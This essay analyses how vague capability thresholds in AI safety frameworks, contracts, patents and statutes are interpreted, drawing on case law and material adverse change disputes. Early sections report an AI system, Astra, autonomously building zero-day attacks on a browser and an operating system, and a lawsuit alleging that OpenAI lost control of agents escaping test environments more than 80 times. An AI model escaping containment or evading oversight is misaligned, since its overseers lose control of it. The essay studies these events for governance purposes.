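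OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack real products, a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. It produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It broke the hardened operating system within 12 hours.

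Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

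The evidence shows that Astra is a very capable hacking system, but it does not neatly satisfy the threshold's wording. OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions Astra met. Its plain-language explanation says Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", which resembles the first condition without "all severity levels" or "critical". OpenAI's own experts reported on two hardened products, which is a low number for "many". Irregular's successes add variety, but they were not against fully hardened targets. The two groups of testers may have meant different things by "hardened", and they used different test setups, since Irregular worked without public internet access. A lawyer might also ask whether telling Astra to try again on the official browser was "human intervention". It probably was not, because the experts supplied a new target but no method, but the framework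 doesn't settle the point.

None of this mattered in September because OpenAI conceded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. If it had instead classified Astra as High and California had sued, the state would have relied on the browser attack and OpenAI on Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets. The system card gives no score at which a model becomes Critical in cybersecurity, although OpenAI does give "indicative" thresholds for biology, such as 31 percent on a virology test. The cyber decision was what the company elsewhere calls a "holistic judgment", and an outsider would have struggled to prove the opposite decision wrong.

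OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised rewrite by early December. In September it judged Astra by the April 2025 wording. The closest later document, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November, describes safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. That arrangement matches the concern OpenAI expressed in August about risks during training, but the document describes current practice and does not replace the definitions of High and Critical.

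### California's lawsuit

California opened a formal investigation of the break-in in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued on 16 November. The state accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

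In its first major case about a loss of control over AI agents, California chose not to cite SB 53, its new AI law, in the caption of the complaint. The caption cites the state's unfair competition law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. SB 53 may still play a part in the case, because the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices and lets the state prove one by showing a violation of another statute.

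In the opening allegations, the California Attorney General claims that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". To prove this, the state needs the assurances, the policies and a record of what happened in the test environment. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A judge can compare such facts with OpenAI's statements without deciding whether any model was High or Critical. Public nuisance likewise concerns the danger the company's conduct creates for the public, and the remedy is an order to remove that danger.

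A claim that OpenAI had breached its framework would have been harder to prove. The state would first have had to show that the Frontier Governance Framework covered experimental models in a test environment. It might have succeeded, since agents that escape a test environment are arguably circumventing oversight. It would then have had to identify a specific promise that OpenAI broke, and the newer document contains fewer specific promises than the older one. The penalties, though, are smaller under the unfair competition law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But the state can count each misleading statement, or perhaps each person who received one, as a violation, and it can also ask for an injunction.

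Access to evidence may have mattered too. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, though OpenAI may show that it cooperated more than the state admits. If the allegation is accurate, the state was poorly placed to prove what an unreleased model could do, but it could still quote what OpenAI had told the public. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed.

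### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic handled both cyber capabilities and pauses differently. Earlier versions of its policy kept cyber operations under investigation as a possible threshold, with no fixed safeguard level. The February 2026 version dropped the category, so a model that could do everything Astra did to the browser would not have crossed any cyber threshold under that version.

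The same version ended Anthropic's original commitment to pause. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world might be less safe. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic held that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be true, but an outsider who doubts it has no threshold to point to and can only dispute the company's confidence in its guardrails.

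Anthropic did keep a threshold for automated research, and it used staff surveys as evidence that its models had not reached it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model's system card reports that none of the 16 employees surveyed believed the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. Some had first given answers that suggested otherwise. Anthropic spoke to them again and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

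Staff who use a model every day can see failures that a benchmark misses, such as a week-long project that drifts off course. Their opinions are evidence, but they would be easy to attack in cross-examination. The respondents worked for the company whose duties depended on the answer, and the company went back to the people whose answers were inconvenient. It may have had good reason, because answers based on a misunderstanding of the question are of little use. A fair procedure would also have included follow-up questions for some of those who said no, in case they had imagined a harder threshold. The sample is also small, and even unanimous staff could be wrong. Even if the 16 had been selected at random, zero out of 16 would be compatible with about one in six employees holding the opposite view (at 95 percent confidence).

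Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by harm. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This definition matches what the company wants to prevent, but it makes the threshold depend on much besides the model. Suppose criminals attempt 200 large attacks a year, each success causes $100 million in harm, and the model raises the success rate from 2 to 5 percent. The additional harm is 200 × 0.03 × $100 million, or $600 million a year. If defenders use the same model to repair their systems and hold the success rate to 3 percent, the additional harm falls to $200 million. The parties would still have to agree on whether either figure is "severe".

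OpenAI's wording avoids most of that calculation because it describes what a model can do to a target, which a laboratory can test directly. Nobody can test a year's worth of crime before releasing a model, so in practice Google DeepMind relies heavily on early-warning tests to flag models that may be approaching a level.

### How much flexibility developers need

Developers have a good case for keeping capability definitions loose. OpenAI retired two of the tests it had used to assess High cyber capability because its models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them. If OpenAI had defined a threshold as a score on either test, it would have had to amend the framework or keep applying a useless number. A fixed score can also mislead while a test is still in use, as with OpenAI's perfect ExploitBench result, which was inflated by flaws the model may already have seen. Loose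 wording also let OpenAI act on 7 August based on preliminary results.

The other argument for letting developers adjust their safeguards is competition. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework's second version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The conditions included a public acknowledgement and a finding that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. A developer that could never adjust might lose its customers to a less careful rival and leave the public no safer.

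Critics answer that the company which benefits from the flexibility also decides when to use it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the second version, praises its clearer structure but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. SB 53 does little to prevent a convenient change, since a developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. The revised threshold can therefore govern a model before anyone outside the company has read it.

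Both sides are right about different parts of the text. The developers' arguments justify loose wording for capabilities, which nobody yet knows how to measure well, but not for the consequences of reaching a threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI could have stated whether High cyber capability requires misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use without knowing anything about future models. The February dispute arose because it did not do so clearly. For "halt further development", OpenAI could likewise have stated which work must stop, who may restart it and what they must publish first, while still leaving "many" and "hardened" to the judgement of its experts.

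## When courts enforce vague terms and when they refuse

A company that stands to lose from a loosely worded threshold can argue that the words are too vague to enforce. The strength of that argument depends on where the words appear. In a contract case, the court asks whether it can tell what the parties agreed. In a patent case, it asks whether competitors can tell what they are forbidden to make, and in a constitutional case, whether a statute gave people fair warning. Precedents from one field are therefore poor guides to the others. The definition of AGI in OpenAI and Microsoft's 2019 contract, a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", would probably be clear enough for a contract but too vague for a patent, and its prospects in a statute would be mixed.

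### Vague words and ambiguous words

*The Interpretation-Construction Distinction* (Solum, 2010) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have more than one sense, from vague terms, which have borderline cases. "Cool" is ambiguous because it can mean chilly or stylish, while "tall" is vague because a man of five feet eleven is neither clearly tall nor clearly not.

The AGI phrase is both ambiguous and vague. "Outperforms" could mean doing better work or doing equally good work for less money, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. Evidence such as an email from the negotiations may resolve these ambiguities. The phrase is also vague about how consistently a system must beat people to "outperform" them, and an email is unlikely to settle that because the drafters probably never decided. Solum argues that courts can usually resolve ambiguity by finding out what the words mean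 in context, but that vagueness requires a further decision about the words' legal effect.

In *Ambiguity in Law*, Garner calls ambiguity a disease of legal drafting but thinks vague words such as "prompt" and "reasonable" are often useful. This is sensible advice for thresholds too. A drafter may have good reason to leave some room in "outperforms", but probably has no good reason to leave unclear whose performance counts.

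A word with a clear meaning can also refer to more than one thing. Schane's *Ambiguity and Misunderstanding in the Law* describes the English case of *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), in which a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on the ship *Peerless*. Two ships had that name. The buyer meant the one that sailed in October, the seller meant the one that sailed in December, and neither knew of the other's ship. Nothing favoured either ship, so the court held that the parties had no contract. The same problem could arise if an AI contract named a test that has two versions.

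### How definite a contract must be

Section 33 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, requires terms to be "reasonably certain". This means they must provide a basis for determining whether a breach has occurred and for giving an appropriate remedy, according to the text quoted in an NYU Law course outline. The Restatement does not bind courts by itself, but New York's highest court cites this section for its own rule.

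A New York lease dispute shows when courts refuse to enforce a vague term. In 1973 a landlord leased a shop to a tenant for five years, with a right to renew at rents "to be agreed upon". When the tenant tried to renew, the landlord asked for $900 a month, but the tenant's appraiser put the market rent at $545.41. The tenant asked the court to set a reasonable rent. In *Martin Deli v. Schumacher* (1981), Judge Fuchsberg, writing for the majority, refused because the parties had agreed only to agree later. He added that the term would have been definite enough if the lease had included a method for setting the rent or referred to an outside standard, such as a price index.

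In the other case, the owner of a Brooklyn nursing home gave a nonprofit operator an option to buy it at a price "determined by the Department", meaning the state health department, under the applicable rules. The department set the price at $3,046,352. The owner refused to sell and later argued that no rule specified how the department should price a building. Judge Kaye (1989), in *Cobble Hill v. Henry & Warren*, enforced the option, finding the price term definite enough because the parties had chosen a third party to fix the price and the department had done so. It also counted against the owner that its president had relied on the deal when he told a sentencing court that he was out of the nursing home business. Kaye held that treating a promise as meaningless should be a "last resort", and that the owner could not keep the property after enjoying the benefits of the bargain.

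Later decisions show that a loose term can be enforceable if the contract names someone to settle it. In *Tonkery v. Martina* (1991), the New York Court of Appeals rejected a challenge to an option that left the price to three appraisers without telling them how to calculate it. But a formula can fail if the contract names no one to complete it, as in *Behrends v White Acre Acquisitions, LLC*, where a New York appeals court found a sale-price formula too indefinite to enforce.

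On this reasoning, OpenAI and Microsoft's 2025 clause was fairly safe from an indefiniteness challenge, even though the published terms gave the expert panel no method. The 2023 version was closer to the shop lease, since the companies still had to agree on a method for forecasting profits. But Microsoft could not unreasonably withhold its consent, which gave a court a standard to apply. The shop's landlord had never accepted such a standard. If the companies had defined AGI as "whatever the parties later agree", the clause would probably have failed.

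English courts draw a similar line. In *Hillas v Arcos* (1932), a timber buyer had an option on 100,000 standards (a measure of volume) of Russian softwood for the following year, but it did not specify the kinds or sizes of wood. The same document had governed the parties' first year of trade and called for wood "of fair specification" in that year. The House of Lords read those words into the option and enforced it. Lord Wright observed that business people often record important deals crudely and in summary, and that judges should not be too clever in finding defects.

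In *Scammell v Ouston* (1941), the same court refused to enforce a deal to buy a van "on hire-purchase terms" over two years. Hire-purchase agreements varied widely in their deposits, instalments and rights on default, and the parties had not chosen among them. The deal had collapsed before delivery, so the judges had no earlier dealings they could use to fill the gap.

Once both sides have carried out a deal, it is difficult to argue that it was too uncertain to bind them, as the English Court of Appeal noted in *Trentham v Archital Luxfer* (1993). Microsoft had supplied money and computing power for years under its agreement with OpenAI, so neither company could easily have persuaded a judge in London or New York that the whole arrangement had never been a contract.

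A court could still discard the trigger and enforce the rest of the contract. In *Nicolene v Simmonds* (1953), a seller of steel bars tried to escape a contract because it referred to "the usual conditions of acceptance", which did not exist. The Court of Appeal ignored the meaningless words and enforced the sale. If an English court did the same to an AGI clause, the licence would continue, so the company relying on the threshold would lose and the other would get a better contract than it had negotiated.

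### What "chicken" meant

If the contract survives, the court has to choose a meaning. In 1957 a New York company sold frozen "chicken" to a Swiss buyer, which expected young birds for frying but received older stewing hens in the larger size. In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp* (1960), Judge Friendly found the word ambiguous and looked for other evidence of its meaning.

The buyer relied on trade usage, the meaning a word customarily has in a business. Because the seller was new to poultry, the buyer had to show either that the seller actually knew of the usage or that the usage was so well established and universal that the seller must have contracted on that basis. One of the buyer's witnesses testified that "chicken" meant a broiler, a young bird, but he was careful to write "broiler" in his own orders. Another had asked the seller which kind of chicken it wanted.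 The seller produced witnesses who used "chicken" for every class of bird.

Other evidence helped the seller. The contract called for government-inspected chicken, and the Department of Agriculture's regulations listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken. Friendly saw force in the argument that the contract had adopted the regulations' definitions. The price also supported the seller's reading, because young birds of the larger size cost 35 to 37 cents a pound on the market and the buyer had offered 33. When the seller's officer asked the buyer's intermediary what kind he wanted, the intermediary answered "any kind of chickens".

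Friendly ruled against the buyer because it had the burden of showing that the contract used "chicken" in the narrower sense of young birds, and had not done so. He did not hold that the word always includes stewing hens, and the buyer may well have meant young birds all along.

A dispute over "outperforms humans" could follow the same course. Suppose a licence ends when the licensor's system "outperforms humans", and the licensor sues for a ruling that it has ended because the system does better work than the average employee in most occupations. The licensee answers that "humans" means skilled professionals. The system does not outperform skilled professionals, so the licensor has to prove that the contract means average employees. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the licence continues.

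Trade usage would probably not help the licensor, since AI companies and their leaders define AGI in different ways. A reference to an outside document might help more. If the contract defined "work" by the US government's classification of occupations, a court could use that classification as Friendly used the poultry regulations. The price of the licence would also be evidence. A licensee that paid a huge sum for ten years of access would hardly have expected to lose it once a system became slightly better than an average office worker.

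### Reading a text against its drafter

Lawyers often invoke *contra proferentem*, the rule that a court should read an unclear clause against the party that drafted it. The rule encourages clear writing and protects people who could not change the wording. It matters most in insurance policies and standard forms. California's Civil Code applies it only when the other rules of interpretation leave a clause uncertain. New York courts also treat it as a last resort and usually do not apply it when experienced companies with lawyers negotiated the text together. In *Persimmon Homes v Ove Arup* (2017), the English Court of Appeal gave the rule a "very limited role" in commercial contracts between parties of equal bargaining power.

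Microsoft could therefore have gained little by pointing out that the AGI definition came from OpenAI's charter. A small business that accepted a developer's standard terms online would have a much better argument. If those terms let the developer raise its prices once its model reached "expert level", a court could interpret that phrase in the business's favour.

The rule that courts read unclear contract terms against the drafter does not directly cover safety frameworks, because a framework is not a contract with the public. Its reasoning still fits, because the developer writes every word, as OpenAI did with the misalignment safeguards it later called ambiguous. A state suing under SB 53 could therefore argue that the developer should bear the risk of its own unclear drafting. The developer would answer that courts usually read unclear penal provisions in favour of the defendant. That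 answer is weaker when the defendant, rather than the legislature, wrote the unclear words.

### When a number is indefinite

Patent law applies a stricter test, and terms that look far more precise than "outperforms humans" have failed it. A patent's claims define what its owner can stop others from making. In *Nautilus v. Biosig* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a claim is invalid if it fails to inform people skilled in the field, with reasonable certainty, about the scope of the invention. The appeals court had struck down only claims that were "insolubly ambiguous". The Supreme Court thought this standard rewarded applicants for writing unclear claims, because competitors unsure of what a claim covers may stay well away from it.

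The patent in *Nautilus* covered a heart-rate monitor for exercise machines, with two electrodes in a "spaced relationship" under each hand, but it didn't specify the distance between them. When the Supreme Court sent the case back, the appeals court upheld the claim because a skilled engineer could work out the limits from what the device was supposed to do. The electrodes could not be further apart than the width of a hand, and they had to be far enough apart to detect separate signals.

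Two patents with numbers did worse. The patent in *Teva v. Sandoz* covered a multiple sclerosis drug made of chains of different lengths, with a molecular weight of "about 5 to 9 kilodaltons". Chemists can describe the weight of such a mixture by its most common chain, by an ordinary average, or by an average that gives heavier chains more influence. In an invented mixture of nine chains of 5 kilodaltons and one of 25, the most common weight is 5 and the ordinary average is (9 × 5 + 25) ÷ 10, or 7. The third measure is the sum of the squared weights divided by the total weight, which is (9 × 25 + 625) ÷ 70, or about 12. The mixture is inside the patent's range on the first two measures and outside it on the third.

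The patent claim did not specify which measure of molecular weight it used. In related applications, the applicants had told one patent examiner that the term meant an average weighted toward heavier molecules and another that it meant the most common weight. The Supreme Court sent the case back over a separate question about appeals, and in 2015 the appeals court held the claim indefinite.

*Dow v. Nova*, decided the same year, concerned plastics that stiffen as they stretch. The patent claim required a "slope of strain hardening coefficient" of at least 1.3. Experts knew of several ways to measure the slope, Dow's expert had devised another, and the methods gave different results. The appeals court had upheld the patent in 2012 under the old test, but later in the same lawsuit it applied *Nautilus* and held the claim invalid, because it was no longer enough that an expert could choose a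 reasonable method and get an answer.

A score threshold can have the same defect. Suppose a contract sets the threshold at 80 percent on a coding test, and a model scores 74 percent with one attempt at each problem and 86 percent with the best of five. The threshold is undefined until the drafters specify how many attempts count, along with the rest of the test setup. They do not need to describe every detail. In *Ethicon v. Covidien* (2015), the appeals court upheld a claim about pressures in a surgical tool because skilled engineers would have known how to measure them. So a drafter can safely leave out a step that every competent tester would perform the same way, but AI testing has few such steps.

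A contract with an incomplete score threshold is not necessarily void. A court would probably choose a method of measurement, since the parties chose their own words and can give evidence of what they meant. Patents, by contrast, bind competitors who had no part in writing them. Safety frameworks are closer to patents in this respect, because one company writes the text and outsiders have to work out its limits.

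### When a statute is too vague

Under the US Constitution, courts can strike down a law that is too vague. *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) gives the usual reasons: people need a reasonable chance to know what a law forbids, officials need standards clear enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement, and vague limits on speech can deter people from saying things that are legal. The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the city's ban on noise that disturbed schools, observing that we can "never expect mathematical certainty from our language".

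Businesses get less protection from vague laws. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court upheld a village rule that required a licence to sell goods "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It explained that courts apply a looser test to economic regulation, partly because businesses can be expected to check the law before acting and can often ask the authorities what it means. Courts also tolerate more vagueness when penalties are civil or when the law punishes only knowing violations, but less when a law threatens free speech.

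The Court has been much stricter about vague laws that can lead to prison or deportation. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with previous convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The law made judges imagine the ordinary case of a crime, estimate how risky it was, and decide whether the risk was serious enough. The Court rejected the argument that the law was valid because some crimes were obviously covered. But it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended the ruling to a similar phrase in deportation law. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring, questioned whether civil laws should get an easier test, since they can impose ruinous fines or take away a person's livelihood.

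A federal court in California applied these ideas to an AI law in March 2026. The law, AB 2013, requires generative AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering at least 12 topics. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the state had not defined "dataset" or "data point" and that an open-ended list of topics left companies unsure what full compliance required. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal noted that xAI had used "dataset" throughout its own complaint with apparent ease. This weakened xAI's argument, just as the poultry buyer had weakened his by writing "broiler" in his own orders. Bernal also thought an open-ended list could still give fair warning.

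The ruling is preliminary. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports the holding as "likely not unconstitutionally vague", and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) notes an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Bernal left open whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from others, because xAI had not alleged that it used any. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A developer challenging a capability threshold before any regulator had applied it would likewise need to bring facts about its own models.

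Free speech may be the better argument for such a developer. Bernal thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning on that ground. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that in September another federal judge barred Montana from enforcing its law on AI-generated political advertisements against a former legislator and his political committee, because the law probably violated the First Amendment. Laws that make developers publish their thresholds also compel speech. A vagueness challenge to SB 53 would face an extra difficulty, because a developer accused of ignoring its framework wrote that framework and could hardly claim it lacked notice of the terms.

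### What would happen to the AGI phrase

A patent claim to any system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" would almost certainly be invalid. A competitor could not tell whether its product was covered, because the claim would not specify the workers, the tasks or the method of comparison, and skilled engineers make the comparison in different ways.

If the phrase appeared in a statute, its validity would depend heavily on the penalty. If a legislature required a licence for such systems, imposed civil fines and let an agency issue guidance, a court would probably uphold the law under *Hoffman Estates*. A developer unsure whether the law covered its system could ask the agency. If the legislature instead made it a crime to train one, the developer would rely on *Johnson* to argue that a jury can judge what a particular model did on particular tasks, but not whether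 those tasks amount to most of the valuable work in an economy. That argument is serious, and a court might well strike the phrase down.

A court would probably enforce a contract containing the phrase, but with a meaning that could surprise both companies. Courts generally ask what words meant when the parties signed, so "economically valuable work" might mean the work that people were paid for in 2019. Suppose, with invented figures, that office work then earned $55 of every $100 in wages and physical work earned $45. By 2026, AI has pushed pay for the office work down to $40, while pay for the physical work hasn't changed. A system that outperforms people at all the office work and none of the physical work covers 55 percent of work at 2019 wages, but only 47 percent at 2026 wages (40 ÷ 85). It therefore counts as AGI only at 2019 wages, and the companies may never have discussed which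 year's wages to use.

Judges can avoid declaring a term meaningless by looking at the parties' earlier dealings, borrowing an outside standard or letting the burden of proof decide a close case. They also don't need to find the exact boundary of a vague term, only to decide which side of it a particular system falls on. Delaware judges have long taken this approach to "material adverse effect", a phrase with no number in it. A company arguing that a contract is too vague has often already benefited from the contract, which makes the argument unattractive.

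Judges are also reluctant to admit that a text has two reasonable meanings. Garner describes a familiar sequence in which a trial court finds that a provision unambiguously means one thing, an appeals court finds that it unambiguously means another, and the highest court settles on a third. Two companies arguing over an AGI clause might therefore end up with a meaning that neither had proposed.

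## Material adverse change clauses: how judges apply a trigger with no number

Months can pass between signing a contract to buy a company and closing the deal. A material adverse change (MAC) clause, also called a "material adverse effect" clause, lets the buyer withdraw if the target company suffers a serious and lasting decline during that time. Like most capability thresholds, the clause makes a great deal of money depend on a change that nobody has defined precisely. Judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have ruled on enough of these clauses to show how a court applies such a trigger.

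### Exceptions, and exceptions to the exceptions

Pfizer's 2009 agreement to buy the drug company Wyeth for about $68 billion contains a material adverse change clause with the usual structure. *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) uses it as its main example. The clause first covers anything "materially adverse" to Wyeth's finances, assets, business or operations. A list of exceptions, known as carve-outs, then excludes changes in the economy, the drug industry, the law and so on. Such a change still counts, however, to the extent that it hurts Wyeth disproportionately compared with other companies in its industry.

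Suppose a new law cuts profits across an industry by 10 percent but cuts the target's profits by 40 percent. The carve-out excludes the industry-wide 10 percent, and the court must decide whether the remaining 30-point loss is material.

This structure leaves the buyer with market risks and the seller with the risks of its own business, which the seller knows best and can do most to control. It is nearly universal. In a survey of large 2008 deals that Choi and Triantis cite, 97 percent let the buyer leave after a material adverse change, and well over 90 percent had a carve-out for general economic conditions.

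The exceptions can be as hard to apply as the general standard. When investors agreed to buy the student lender Sallie Mae in 2007, the contract's definition of a material adverse change excluded changes in the law, except student-lending laws that were "more adverse" than proposals the company had already disclosed. After Congress passed a new student-lending law, the buyers tried to leave without paying a $900 million termination fee. Sallie Mae argued that the new law had to be materially worse than the disclosed proposals, rather than the old law. The judge found that reading intuitive but remarked that the parties could easily have written it into the contract. They settled before he ruled.

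### How long a decline must last

In the leading case, Tyson Foods agreed to buy the meatpacker IBP for $3.2 billion and then tried to withdraw, partly because IBP's quarterly earnings had fallen 64 percent from a year earlier. The clause had no carve-outs, so Tyson could cite any kind of bad news. In June 2001 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes without a jury, found no material adverse effect and ordered Tyson to complete the purchase. CNN's *Tyson ordered to buy IBP* (2001) reports that Vice Chancellor Leo Strine thought any damages award would have been "staggeringly large".

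Strine read the clause as a "backstop" against unknown events that threaten a company's earning power "in a durationally significant manner", as quoted in Weil's *A Delaware Case Has Finally Determined That There is Such a Thing*. A "short-term hiccup in earnings" was not enough. He based this reading on what would matter to a reasonable buyer. A company that buys a meatpacker to run it for decades should care little about one bad winter. Strine was applying New York law, which governed the contract, as LSD.Law's *In Re IBP, Inc., Shareholders Litigation* notes, but Delaware judges have since adopted his reading.

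A different buyer might reasonably care about a shorter period. When the retailer Finish Line tried to escape its $1.5 billion purchase of the shoe company Genesco, a Tennessee judge observed that Finish Line had planned to pay its debts from Genesco's earnings, so even a temporary fall in earnings could make the plan fail. Finish Line still lost on this point, because the fall came from general economic conditions and had not affected Genesco disproportionately.

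In *Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008), Vice Chancellor Stephen Lamb explained that a decline must normally last years rather than months to count as a material adverse change. Hexion had agreed to buy Huntsman, another chemical company, for $10.6 billion. They disagreed about almost every aspect of measurement, including which definition of earnings to use, whether to compare quarters or years, and whether missed forecasts counted. Lamb looked mainly at yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), and found that neither the 3 percent fall in 2007 nor the further 7 percent fall forecast for 2008 was close to large enough.

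Lamb also put the burden of proof on Hexion, the party seeking to be excused from performing. The contract made the absence of a material adverse change a condition of closing, so Hexion could have argued that Huntsman had to prove the condition was met. Lamb held that the party invoking the change bears the burden unless the contract clearly provides otherwise. He also criticised Hexion for choosing and steering its experts to get the opinion it wanted on Huntsman's solvency.

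### Akorn: a decline that was enough

No Delaware court had let a buyer end a merger on this ground before 2018, according to Kramer Levin. Fresenius, a German healthcare company, had agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's results then collapsed. The court compared each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier:

| Quarter | Revenue | Operating income | Earnings per share |
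|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2017 | −29% | −84% | −96% |
| Third quarter of 2017 | −29% | −89% | −105% |
| Fourth quarter of 2017 | −34% | −292% | −300% |
| First quarter of 2018 | −27% | −134% | −170% |

A fall of more than 100 percent means a profit became a loss. IBP's 64 percent fall had lasted a quarter, whereas Akorn's decline had lasted a full year and showed no sign of ending. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster traced Akorn's decline mainly to new competitors for its best-selling drugs and the loss of an important contract. He treated these as Akorn's own problems rather than the industry's, and found that Akorn had in any case suffered disproportionately compared with its peers.

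Akorn replied that Fresenius had known about these risks when it signed. Laster rejected the argument because the contract had no carve-out for known risks, although Strine's phrase "unknown events" might have suggested one. Both sides of an AI contract usually expect rapid progress, and under Laster's approach, a party that wants to exclude expected changes has to say so in the contract.

Fresenius's second ground was Akorn's false promise that it complied with drug regulations. Akorn's laboratories had serious, widespread data integrity problems. The contract excused Fresenius on this ground only if the consequences would reasonably be expected to amount to a material adverse effect. Laster estimated the cost of repairing the problems, including delays to new drugs, at about $900 million, or 21 percent of Akorn's $4.3 billion equity value. He found this amount material, but warned against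 treating the percentage as a fixed line or assuming that courts would always measure regulatory harm against a company's value.

According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Debevoise Discusses Delaware Chancery Ruling on a Material Adverse Event* (2018), the 246-page opinion was the first "in memory" in which a Delaware court released the buyer of a public company because of a material adverse change. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed it within months.

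### Larger shocks that were not enough

Buyers who hoped that *Akorn* had lowered the standard soon lost three cases. Boston Scientific had agreed to pay up to $275 million for Channel Medsystems, a company with a single medical device. Channel then discovered that its head of quality had falsified records, including some in its application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as part of a scheme to steal about $2.6 million. The problem closely resembled Akorn's, but Channel repaired the damage and the FDA approved the device on schedule. In 2019 the Court of Chancery ordered Boston Scientific to buy the company, because the buyer had not shown that a serious effect on the business was ever reasonably likely.

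*Snow Phipps v. KCAKE* (2021) concerned a $550 million deal to buy DecoPac, which sells cake decorations to supermarkets. Sales fell sharply when the Covid-19 pandemic began and people stopped holding parties, but they started to recover within weeks. Vice Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick found the decline too brief to be material, and held that a carve-out for the effects of government orders covered it anyway.

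In *Bardy v. Hill-Rom* (2021), Bardy made one product, a heart-monitoring patch. Medicare had paid around $365 per patch for years, according to Morris James' *Chancery Finds Change in Product's Medicare Reimbursement Rate*. Soon after Hill-Rom agreed to buy Bardy, Medicare's regional contractor cut the rate by 60 percent according to Goodwin's *Acquirer Beware* (2021), or by more than 50 percent according to Paul, Weiss. Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights still ordered Hill-Rom to complete the purchase.

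Hill-Rom had failed to prove that the low rate would last. MedTech Dive reports that the rate was still open to revision, so the buyer was asking the court to predict a regulator's decision. The contract also excluded changes in healthcare law from the clause, unless a change hurt Bardy disproportionately compared with "similarly situated" companies. Only one rival, iRhythm, made a sufficiently similar product, and the cut had hurt it too. If the peer group had included every medical device company, Bardy would have appeared disproportionately harmed. Sidley's *In Case of Emergency, Break Glass* treats the case as a lesson in drafting the disproportionate-harm exception.

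The percentages in these cases measure different things, so ranking the cases by them would be misleading. Akorn's 21 percent was a share of the whole company's value, while Bardy's 60 percent was a cut in one price that the government might reverse. Hill-Rom had also foreseen some risk from Medicare, which the parties addressed with an earnout, under which the buyer pays part of the price later if the business meets agreed targets.

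### Why the parties leave the number out

A contract could let the buyer leave if yearly earnings fall by 40 percent. In IBP, Strine encouraged parties to write more precise clauses, and lawyers repeated the advice after the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. Some contracts contain numbers. The 2007 agreement to buy Goodman Global, a maker of air conditioners, required the company to have EBITDA of at least $255 million for the year. In *Nip v. Checkpoint Systems* (2004), a Texas court readily found a material adverse change because the loss of one customer exceeded the clause's $50,000 threshold. But such terms are rare in large mergers, and Choi and Triantis found little sign that the advice had changed practice.

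Parties leave the number out of a material adverse change clause partly because neither side may accept the other's figure. Any figure will also be wrong in some cases. A company may lose 45 percent of its earnings to a strike that ends next month, or only 5 percent in the quarter when its main product becomes obsolete. Saving on drafting costs cannot be the whole reason, because the parties to billion-dollar deals can afford good lawyers, and share prices and audited earnings are easy to look up.

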